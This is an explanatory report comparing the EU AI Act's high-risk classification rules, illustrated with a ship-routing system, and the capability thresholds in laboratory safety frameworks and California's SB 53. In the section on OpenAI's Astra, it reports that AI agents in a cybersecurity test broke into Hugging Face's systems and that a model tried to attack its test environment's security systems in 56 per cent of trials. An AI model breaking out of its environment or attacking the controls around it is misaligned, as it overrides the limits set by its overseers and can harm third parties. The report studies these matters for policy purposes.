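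The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. They came from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that uses AI to collect cases, mostly from the media. Almost half were outside the Act or sufficiently covered by other EU law. About 30 per cent warranted closer review, and a third of those, roughly 380 incidents, probably fell within the eight areas. Listed uses seemed to cover a "substantial portion" of these, but a "considerable number" did not clearly match any listed use. Many of the unmatched incidents involved political disinformation. The Commission did not give precise proportions because the database summaries were often too brief to classify the incidents reliably.

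This is useful evidence of possible coverage gaps inside the eight areas, and it comes from the body responsible for proposing additions, but it is a poor guide to gaps outside those areas. The Commission sorted the incidents into six categories: outside the Act, covered by the rules for regulated products, covered by the transparency rules, hypothetical, possibly prohibited, and possibly within Annex III. It had no category for a harmful system that comes under the Act but fits none of the eight areas, so a ship-routing accident would not have had an obvious category.

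Makers of self-help chatbots present them as wellbeing tools, and the Commission could not place most of them under any listed use. It decided to monitor them and gather evidence before considering a change. This is a cautious response to uncertain evidence, but people may have to come to harm before the tier changes.

### The case for a list

With a list, providers can be certain of a system's tier before they sell it, which they need because high-risk systems must comply as soon as they reach the market. The tier is also the same in every member state and doesn't change after an unlucky accident. Sorting by estimated risk would be less predictable, because honest providers could reach different estimates and a dishonest one could engage in the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe.

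It is less clear how much certainty providers get in practice. In 2023, appliedAI classified 106 enterprise systems and found no clear tier for about 42 of them. An unclear rating is not an error, and the law has changed since the drafts appliedAI used, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a study by Hanif and colleagues that gave early evidence that people without legal training can classify systems accurately using a decision tree, but that study also relied on a draft.

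Schnitzer and colleagues based their own questionnaire on the Act's final text, and two legal experts checked it. It covered the Act's scope, the banned practices, the product rules, Annex III, the exemption and the transparency duties. Ten of the 11 people observed using it answered follow-up questions, and half of those who rated their confidence felt able to classify a system on their own with the tool. Among the 67 who worked alone, definitions and examples were the most popular forms of help. Only six people clicked for an expert's contact details, yet the group rated having an expert available above everything else they were asked about.

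Of the 21 people who had trouble with particular questions, nine mentioned the one about whether another EU product law covered their system and required an outside body to assess it. That question concerns Article 6(1), not the Annex III list, and answering it can take detailed knowledge of some 20 laws. The list may therefore be easier to use than the overall results suggest.

None of these studies provides an error rate for the final Act. To measure one, researchers would need a set of systems with agreed classifications, and the hardest cases may not have them until authorities and courts have ruled. The guidelines should help, but the draft has more than 450 numbered paragraphs, which is long for a scheme whose main attraction is simplicity.

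A list is also easy to apply, since the provider can use it without studying each customer's ships and crews. The European Commission wants to spare most systems in the eight areas unnecessary burdens. These are strong reasons against demanding a full risk assessment for every product, but weaker reasons against asking a few crude questions. The router's provider does not need a probability model to know that its product chooses courses for ships and that ships can sink in storms.

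The democratic argument for the list is that the European Parliament and the member states' governments chose its eight areas, and officials cannot add new ones by themselves. This matters most where people disagree about values, such as over how much automated credit scoring or border checks threaten people's rights. People disagree less about physical harms such as drowning. Legislators are entitled to decide that ship-routing software needs no special duties, perhaps because the master remains responsible for the ship. But you cannot tell from the list whether legislators considered a missing use and left it out, or whether nobody thought of it.

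## The EU test for safety components

The example router is not on the Annex III list, but an AI system can also be high-risk under Article 6(1), as a safety component of a regulated product. A component can meet Article 3(14)'s definition of a safety component in two ways. It may have a safety function, meaning its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Or it may meet the failure test, meaning its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", whatever its purpose.

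According to its brochure, the router has no safety function, but its failure could send a ship into a storm. The failure test would probably put the router in the high-risk tier if it applied to every AI system, but it applies only to certain products and, on one reading of the Act, certain infrastructure.

### Purpose and failure

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission calls the safety function "intent based" and the failure test "consequences and risk based".

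| | Safety function | Failure test |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | What the provider intends the system to do | What happens if the system fails |
| Main evidence | Instructions, technical documentation and promotional material | The system's architecture, the ways it can fail and their effects |
| Provider's control over the result | High | Lower |

A provider may be able to remove a stated safety function by rewriting its documents. It can change the result of the failure test only by changing the product, for example by adding a backup that keeps people safe when the AI is wrong. The failure test is therefore a better defence against strategic labelling, although the provider still does the failure analysis and could do it badly.

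The Commission's definition of failure includes wrong outputs, outages, delays and a gradual loss of accuracy, even when the cause lies outside the product, such as data in an unexpected format. A failure endangers people if, for instance, it puts a product into an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. Financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience do not count.

The danger must be more than theoretical, but the Commission sets no minimum probability and does not grade injuries by severity. A lift door that could break someone's arm and a boiler that could explode both meet the test. The failure test is therefore a crude form of consequence-based tiering, since a component either meets it or does not.

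The Commission's main example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function. But if the appliance's design means a software fault could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, the software is a safety component.

An efficiency program could make a boiler more likely to produce carbon monoxide when a sensor fails. Burning one litre of methane completely takes about 9.5 litres of air. A boiler normally uses more than that, but the extra air carries heat up the flue, so the program reduces it. Suppose an ordinary boiler uses 12 litres and the program cuts this to 10.5. If a faulty sensor then makes the boiler supply 15 per cent less air than intended, the ordinary boiler would still get 10.2 litres and burn cleanly, but the optimised one would get only 8.9 litres and start to produce carbon monoxide.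 The program saves energy by reducing the safety margin, much as a routing program can save fuel by taking a ship close to bad weather.

If a separate sensor cut off the gas whenever carbon monoxide appeared, the same fault would only leave the house cold, and the software would probably not be a safety component. Whether software is a safety component depends on the whole appliance, so a company that supplies only the software may not be able to work it out alone.

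The Commission contrasts the gas software with a program that learns a household's habits and schedules the heating to save energy. If the scheduler fails, the residents are uncomfortable or pay higher bills, so it meets neither part of the definition. However, the Commission notes that a smart thermostat could be a safety component in some designs and conditions of use, particularly around children and vulnerable people. Losing heat on a cold night can be dangerous for a frail person.

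Software that times a lift's doors may be meant to move people efficiently, but it can injure someone if it misses an obstacle. A lane assistant sold as a convenience can steer a car into a collision, and a program meant to reduce chemical use on a farm can spray someone standing nearby. All of these could be safety components, but a music recommender in a toy could not, because nobody gets hurt if it picks the wrong song.

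In each example that meets the failure test, the software acts on a machine. The example router instead gives advice to a person, who then decides what to do. However, the Commission says that the test covers systems that "control or influence hazardous processes", and "influence" could include advice.

### What changed in 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mainly to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament wanted to go further and proposed changes to the rules on safety components and a much lighter regime for all products then subject to the full high-risk duties.

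According to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the member states' governments did not support the "radical change" of largely exempting medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. But the Council's presidency, which negotiates for the governments, offered a compromise package that included a narrower definition of "safety component". The stated aim was "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems" that count as high-risk.

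Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Euronews (2026) reported that they had discussed exempting medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and watercraft, but exempted only machinery. Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The European Union explains in the preamble to the new law that providers could not tell from the old definition whether their systems were safety components, so the high-risk tier might take in more systems than the risks justified. The law firm DLA Piper describes the same uncertainty about when a performance, convenience or optimisation feature becomes a safety component. The new law contains four relevant rules.

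| Provision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Article 3(14), as amended | A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. |
| Article 6(1a) | A system is not a safety component if its only use is for non-safety aspects of optimisation, user assistance, efficient service, automation, convenience or quality control. |
| Article 6(1b) | Despite Article 6(1a), a system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. |
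| Article 6(1c) | A product does not count for Article 6(1) if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. |

Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) largely cancel each other out. If a system only optimises but its failure would endanger people, it was already a safety component under the old failure test, and Article 6(1b) keeps it one. Otherwise, it was never a safety component. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents the change as sparing products whose AI only assists users or optimises performance, provided that its failure poses no health or safety risk, but those products should already have been outside the high-risk tier.

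The main benefit may therefore be to reassure cautious manufacturers that would have treated every AI feature as high-risk and now have a clear reason not to. However, providers may see the word "optimisation" in Article 6(1a) and stop reading. A provider that does so with the gas software makes an application error, because Article 6(1b) puts the software back in the high-risk tier.

The one real difference in wording is that the failure test in Article 3(14) covers damage to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser that could ruin a neighbour's crops but could not hurt anyone would meet the failure test, but Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it and Article 6(1b) does not bring it back. Someone could argue that preventing property damage is itself a safety matter, in which case Article 6(1a) would not apply. For ships, this could decide the status of software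 that puts only the cargo at risk.

The amended definition has been in force since 27 July 2026. The classification rules in Article 6, including the new paragraphs, apply to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028, eight months after they apply to systems listed in Annex III. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

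In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) warn that any further narrowing of the definition of a safety component could push AI-supported braking out of the high-risk tier. They describe a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and apply the brakes. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise a person and the truck keeps going. Under the current wording, the brake is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure could cause them. The special treatment of machinery affects the forklift more immediately, because the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply to it directly.

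### Regulated products

Article 6(1) classifies a safety component as high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an independent body checks that the product meets the legal requirements. An AI system that is itself such a product can also qualify.

The laws in Annex I cover products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. The list is closed, and the Commission cannot treat a product as covered merely because it is dangerous. The AI does not have to be physically inside the product, since an add-on, a software update or a remote service can count as a component. The example router is therefore not excluded just because it runs on a server ashore.

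EU product laws use a standard set of assessment procedures. In the simplest, known as module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. Lawmakers generally reserve it for simple, low-risk goods and require an outside body to help assess more complex or dangerous ones. Some laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid the outside body by following official technical standards. The Commission takes the view that this choice does not change the AI's tier. Otherwise, the AI in two identical toys could fall into different tiers because one manufacturer chose to check its own product.

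The requirement for an outside assessment takes consequences into account indirectly. The lawmakers who wrote the product laws considered how much harm each type of product could do when they chose the assessment procedures, and the AI Act relies on their judgement. This approach is practical because the product laws draw on long experience of accidents, and a manufacturer can look up which procedure applies without estimating probabilities.

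But the lawmakers judged the product, and most did so before AI was a common part of it. If they left a type of product unregulated because it used to be harmless, or because a skilled person did the work, adding AI to it does not put it on the list. The failure test cannot correct this, because it applies only to products that Annex I already covers.

The gas software meets all the conditions. Annex I covers gas appliances, and the law on them requires an outside body to examine the design. If a fault in the software could produce carbon monoxide, the software is high-risk and the full duties will apply to it from August 2028. None of those duties would apply to a similar efficiency program for a machine that no Annex I law covers, even if a fault in it could kill as many people.

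### Critical infrastructure

The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III also covers AI systems "intended to be used" as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. A system can fall under this entry even if no product law applies to it. According to the draft guidelines, the entry is meant to prevent failures that could endanger many people and disrupt society.

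The European Commission nevertheless reads the entry narrowly. To qualify, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a dangerous fault, shutting equipment down or limiting the damage. Systems that only inform, support, organise or optimise are not covered. The Commission would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

| Infrastructure | High-risk | Not high-risk |
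|---|---|---|
| Roads | Changing traffic lights to suit the traffic | Analysing traffic to suggest ways to improve its flow |
| Bridges and pipelines | Detecting heavy objects on a vulnerable bridge | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Data centres and networks | Controlling a fire alarm | Predicting the load on a network |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Detecting anomalies for a human operator to check |

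The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart. Both systems look for unusual patterns in data from a working grid, and both leave the decision to someone else. They seem to differ in how critical that decision is, which depends on its consequences. The bridge example is also awkward. The Commission counts the detector as high-risk although operators can manage the bridge without it, and compares it to an emergency button. But it excludes one kind of predictive maintenance for roads partly because such maintenance is only one of several precautions.

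The Commission also uses consequences to justify some of its examples. It says a key advantage of an intelligent traffic-control system is better traffic flow, but it classes the system as high-risk, partly because a malfunction would cause gridlock, block ambulances and lead to more accidents at busy junctions. Here the Commission applies the reasoning of the failure test to a system that could easily be sold as an optimiser.

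Even a system with a direct protective function is high-risk under this entry only if a member state has designated its operator as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Designation is a reasonable proxy for scale, since a failure at a large water company could affect more people than one at a small company. But the operator does not have to tell its suppliers that it has been designated. Providers may therefore be unable to determine the tier from their own information, although legal certainty is one of the main arguments for having a list. The Commission suggests that a provider can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that the operator can write them into the contract.

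The Commission interprets "road traffic" as traffic on surface roads and expressly excludes waterways. Its high-risk examples still include a system that links water levels to the management of locks, because that system protects road infrastructure.

### The draft guidelines and Article 6(1b)

The Commission published its draft in May, after the political deal but before the amendments became law, so it still quotes the old Article 3(14). But its explanation of a safety function already closely matches the new law, and its treatment of regulated products should need little change. Under the draft, an optimiser in a gas appliance has no safety function but can qualify as a safety component through the failure test, and Article 6(1b) gives the same result.

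The infrastructure chapter fits the Act less well. The Commission first requires a safety component "within the meaning of Article 3(14)", which includes the failure test, but then says that a system qualifies only if it performs one of six safety functions, which omits the failure test. Under Article 6(1b), however, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". That provision has no exception for infrastructure, and Article 6(1a), to which it relates, applies for the purposes of the whole Act.

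Suppose a designated electricity company uses AI to share loads between transformers and reduce energy losses. A bad output could overload a transformer and start a fire, and no independent system would stop it. Under the draft, the program is not high-risk because it is an optimiser without a protective function. Under Article 6(1b), however, it is a safety component, and since it also helps to run the electricity supply, it appears to belong in the high-risk tier.

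The Commission could defend its reading in two ways. First, the entry covers systems "intended to be used" as safety components, which suggests that purpose should decide. But Article 6(1) uses the same phrase for regulated products, and there the Commission applies the failure test. The second and better argument comes from recital 55 in the Act's preamble, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property. This supports the idea of a direct protective function, but a preamble can only help interpret an article, not override it.

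The disagreement affects fewer systems than it might seem. Several of the systems the draft excludes, such as software that forecasts electricity demand, would also be excluded under the failure test, because separate equipment keeps people safe if the AI fails. The two readings differ when an optimiser can cause physical harm and no independent safeguard would prevent it, which is also when extra duties would be most useful. The draft's example of software that forecasts grid imbalances is also a difficult case, because the Commission accepts that its errors can affect grid stability.

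The Commission could resolve the conflict in the final guidelines. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the consultation would close on 23 July, one day before the EU published the amending law. The guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are likely to follow them. A provider who relies on the draft's reading may therefore face little trouble until a court disagrees with it.

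### The example router

The failure test alone makes a strong case for placing the router in the high-risk tier. If the router misplaces a storm, its output is incorrect, and a ship that follows the route could end up in dangerous seas. The provider could reply that the weather is the hazard and that the master decides whether to accept the route. The Commission's examples of software that acts directly on a machine give this reply some support. But the router plainly influences a hazardous activity, and accidents at sea have shown that bad weather information can contribute to deaths.

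The router may also have a safety function. Its provider sells it as a fuel optimiser, but the router also rejects routes with forecast waves above 6 metres. If the provider states in the technical documentation that this limit protects crews, the limit could be evidence that safety is one of the router's intended purposes.

None of this makes the router high-risk. Under Article 6(1), it would have to be a regulated product or part of one. The most relevant law is the Marine Equipment Directive, which covers equipment that international conventions require ships to carry and that needs official approval. It applies only to ships flying the flag of an EU member state, so it doesn't cover a container ship registered in Panama or Liberia. The conventions require masters to plan their voyages, but they don't require ships to carry weather-routing software, and a route sent by email is not approved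 marine equipment.

The router also falls outside the infrastructure entry, because the entry leaves out shipping and a fuel optimiser has no direct protective function. Road traffic is the only kind of transport that the AI Act takes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The directive also includes companies that carry freight by sea, so a member state could designate a container line as critical, but that would not bring the router under the entry.

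Suppose the provider also sells the router inside an electronic chart display, the screen on which officers plot the ship's course. Most large merchant ships must carry one. On a ship under an EU flag, the display needs approval under the Marine Equipment Directive, and an outside body must assess it. If a routing error could endanger the ship, the AI is probably a safety component and the conditions of Article 6(1) are met. The case is stronger if the display also sends the course to the autopilot. The built-in router is then high-risk, although its code and its possible errors are the same.

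The classification has little effect on marine equipment. Products in Section A of Annex I are subject to the AI Act's full high-risk duties, but marine equipment is in Section B, along with cars, aircraft, railways and now machinery. Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to Section B products, plus some rules on supervised testing once the sector's own law contains the high-risk requirements. Article 60a lets member states allow tests in real conditions. Most of the other articles amend existing laws or deal with transition and review.

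None of these articles directly requires the provider of the built-in router to manage its risks, keep logs or design it for human oversight. One of them, Article 105, amends the Marine Equipment Directive to require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards for AI safety components on ships. Those requirements could eventually apply to the router through maritime law.

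This is a defensible way to regulate ships, because maritime authorities know more about bridge equipment than a general AI regulator does, and a single set of tests avoids duplication. Unlike the emailed router, the chart display still has to pass its existing assessment. But the existing standards deal mainly with whether a display shows charts and the ship's position correctly. They may do little to test whether a machine-learned forecast has put a storm in the wrong place.

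The EU has set no date for the new maritime requirements. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add equivalent protections to the Machinery Regulation, which moved to Section B in 2026. The preamble says only that the other Section B laws will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

A third version of the router would be subject to stricter rules. Recreational craft are in Section A, and the larger seagoing ones need an outside assessment before sale. If a boatbuilder installs the router in a new 15-metre yacht, the router could be a high-risk safety component, with all the duties that follow.

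| Version of the router | Product law in Annex I | High-risk? | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed to a container ship | None | No | None |
| Built into an approved chart display on an EU-flagged ship | Marine equipment, Section B | Probably | None directly; maritime law may add similar requirements |
| Built into a new 15-metre yacht | Recreational craft, Section A | Probably | Full duties from August 2028 |

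The same software is therefore subject to the heaviest duties on a yacht that might carry six people and to none on a container ship with a crew of 25. The difference comes from the product laws, which apply according to the kind of equipment the software belongs to and, for marine equipment, the ship's flag. The failure test doesn't explain it, because it gives much the same answer for all three versions. The emailed router is in a light tier because of a coverage gap. To close that gap, the EU would have to bring routing software under one of the laws in Annex I or add shipping to Annex III, because rewording the failure test would not close it.

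## Capability thresholds in laboratory frameworks and law

The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for or which product it belongs to. That works poorly for the large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which have no single use. The same model can draft a wedding speech or help someone break into a power company's computers. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, and a list would not stop criminals. But the developer can test what the model can do before releasing it, so capability became the usual basis for classifying general models. In a timeline of the AI Act, the European Parliament's research service describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

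The laboratories wrote their own rules first. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research institute GovAI.

### From a severe outcome to a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading laboratories' industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers typically set a capability threshold by working backwards from the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They use past cases, such as the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, to help identify these outcomes. They then make assumptions about possible attackers, from novices to well-resourced groups, and about the tools and skills each would need.

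The developer next works out which ability the model would have to supply. Suppose a criminal gang can already write convincing emails and encrypt stolen files, but cannot find unknown flaws in well-protected networks. A model that writes better emails would change little, so the developer sets the threshold at finding flaws, the ability the gang lacks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its critical levels this way, as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths.

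The developer then tests for that ability, preferably with the extra software and computing time that an attacker might add. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier "alert threshold", because a model could improve between rounds of testing.

Finally, the developer attaches safeguards to the threshold. Some block misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or monitoring accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief who copied them could remove the other safeguards.

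The developer chooses which abilities to test for based on their consequences, but the model's tier then depends mainly on its test results. If the developer overlooks an outcome when choosing what to test for, it never sets a threshold for that outcome, and better testing will not reveal the omission.

### Thresholds and what they trigger

The main frameworks in use in late 2026 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and one from Google DeepMind. The table gives one threshold from each.

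| Developer and version | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters on the model's use, access controls, tests by hired attackers and protection of the weights |
| OpenAI, 2 | Given just a general goal, the model can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
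| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger security for the weights, a written safety case and a review before release |
| Meta, 2 | The model would "substantially contribute to the execution of any of the threat scenarios" Meta has identified | Meta must define, implement and validate safeguards before it goes ahead |

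("Uplift" is the extra help a model gives an attacker.)

Anthropic's thresholds now bind the company less tightly than they did. GovAI explains that under its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but under the new approach crossing a threshold no longer guarantees the strictest response. Halting conditions are common elsewhere, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found them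 in eight of twelve developers' policies.

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at every stage from training to release, including isolated test environments, alignment training, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions.

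Meta calls its approach "outcomes-led". It starts with catastrophic outcomes, develops scenarios that could lead to them and identifies the abilities each scenario needs. The other laboratories also start from severe outcomes, so Meta differs mainly in its threshold, which depends on how much a model would contribute to a scenario and takes the planned release and intended uses into account. This could work well for a ship-routing system, whose danger depends on where people use it, but Meta currently covers only chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It holds workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes, so the list can grow, although the loss of a single ship is unlikely to qualify.

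### The first model at OpenAI's critical level

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced Astra, the first model the company had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that some of the test material had leaked into Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on this version and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

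OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold therefore affected the release but didn't keep the model off the market for long.

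OpenAI had earlier paused some of its training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet placed any other model at the Critical level, so the models responsible were in a lower tier. OpenAI later recreated similar conditions to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

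The more capable model therefore behaved better in this test. The result covers one kind of task, and OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to respect security restrictions. Still, it shows that a more capable model can be less likely to cause harm, which is a problem for any scheme that sorts models by ability alone.

### Compute in the AI Act

The AI Act has a class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of a model above this threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change it. Providers in the class must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect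 the models from theft.

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text or other data) it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 4.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which puts it above the EU's line. A weather model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²¹, roughly 1,700 times less than the EU figure.

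Compute is a proxy for capability, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains, and an authority can check it against a developer's records. But compute is calculated from a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, and neither indicates whether someone will use the model to steer a ship.

The EU has left much of the practical detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one commitment, which requires providers to decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for these models. Following the code therefore doesn't give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

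### California's numerical definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law to set duties for developers of the largest models. As enacted in September 2025, it applies to general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. The model with 500 billion parameters would fall between the two thresholds. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

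The law first applies a compute threshold, then requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk partly by consequence, as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

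A ship accident could meet the numerical thresholds. A cruise ship can carry thousands of people, and a large container ship with 20,000 containers worth an average of $50,000 each has $1 billion of cargo aboard. But if either ship sank because a model gave bad advice in good faith, the accident would not involve any of the three kinds of conduct.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain the company's compliance with SB 53 and the EU code, uses similar figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These are far lower than the figures in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI lowered the financial figure at least a hundredfold but kept the upper tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons almost word for word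 the same. This may be reasonable, since a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon threatens far more than 50 people. But it suggests that which dangers a framework covers matters more in practice than the number of deaths in its definition.

Anthropic also keeps its own definition of "catastrophic risk" separate from the legal one. In its own policy, it uses the term for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it covers the legal definition in other documents.

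### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in hardened systems. A risk threshold describes how much danger is too much, such as an increase of more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a €20 billion cyberattack.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled, because these directly address what people care about, but harder to apply reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also argued that regulators were the most appropriate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

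Since then, the two types have begun to merge. Google DeepMind now defines its critical levels for misuse partly by additional expected harm, which one can write as

ΔH = (p₁ − p₀) × s

where p₀ is the probability of an attack without the model, p₁ is the probability with it and s is the severity. Suppose a €20 billion attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year without generative AI and a 1.5 per cent chance with the new model. The additional expected harm is €100 million a year.

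The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Google DeepMind defines the threshold by comparing the model with a world without generative AI, but it may also consider which other models are publicly available when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model has already raised the chance to 1.4 per cent, the new one adds only 0.1 points, or €20 million. That is a fair estimate of the difference one release makes, but if several developers reason this way, each could approve a model because of the others, and none would be responsible for the total increase in risk.

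Google DeepMind also added lower "tracked" levels in April 2026 to cover less extreme consequences, but only in the areas it already monitors. One covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

Anthropic has gone further by replacing much of its fixed system of levels with risk reports, which describe a model's abilities, the threats it could pose, the safeguards and the overall risk. Its table now lists "capability or usage" thresholds, including one for AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have some capacity to act independently and deceive people. This threshold considers the setting as well as the model's ability, much as a safety engineer would. But the harm it addresses is sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, so a general model that plans voyages would not meet it just because ships'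 masters rely on the model.

This approach can take account of facts that a test score misses. It also leaves more to the developer's judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. An outsider can check whether a model passed a published test more easily than whether a long argument about overall risk is sound.

### Laboratories also sort by use

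A laboratory may also vary access to the same model according to who wants it and why. OpenAI plans to expand access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities for people who find and fix security flaws. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that block dangerous requests about biology. These arrangements are sensible because a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask similar questions, but they depend on the laboratory knowing the user's real purpose.

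Usage policies, the rules customers accept when they use a model, rely more heavily on stated purpose. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 listed law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing, academic testing and admissions, and journalism as high-risk uses. For consumer products, it required businesses to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose their use of AI. The list did not include transport or other physical operations.

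OpenAI's October 2025 policy came closer to covering them. It prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Meta's 2025 policy for its Llama 4 models was the most explicit. It listed the operation of transport technologies, critical infrastructure and heavy machinery among the activities it prohibited because they risk death or injury.

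If the example router's provider built its product on one of these models, the provider's obligations would depend on the model. Anthropic's high-risk requirements would not apply, because the router is not on the list and the customers are shipping companies. Under OpenAI's policy, the provider could say that a master reviews every route. Meta's prohibition might rule the product out, though the provider could argue that advising a ship is not operating it. All three policies are private contracts. A laboratory that sees only questions about waves and fuel may not realise that a ship is following the answers.

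### The example router

The original router is a narrow system made up of a weather model, a ship model and a program that searches for cheap routes. A second version could use a general model, which would read the forecasts, run the search and write the email to the master.

| | Narrow router | Router built on a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory frameworks | None applies | The laboratory tests the general model for the dangers on its list |
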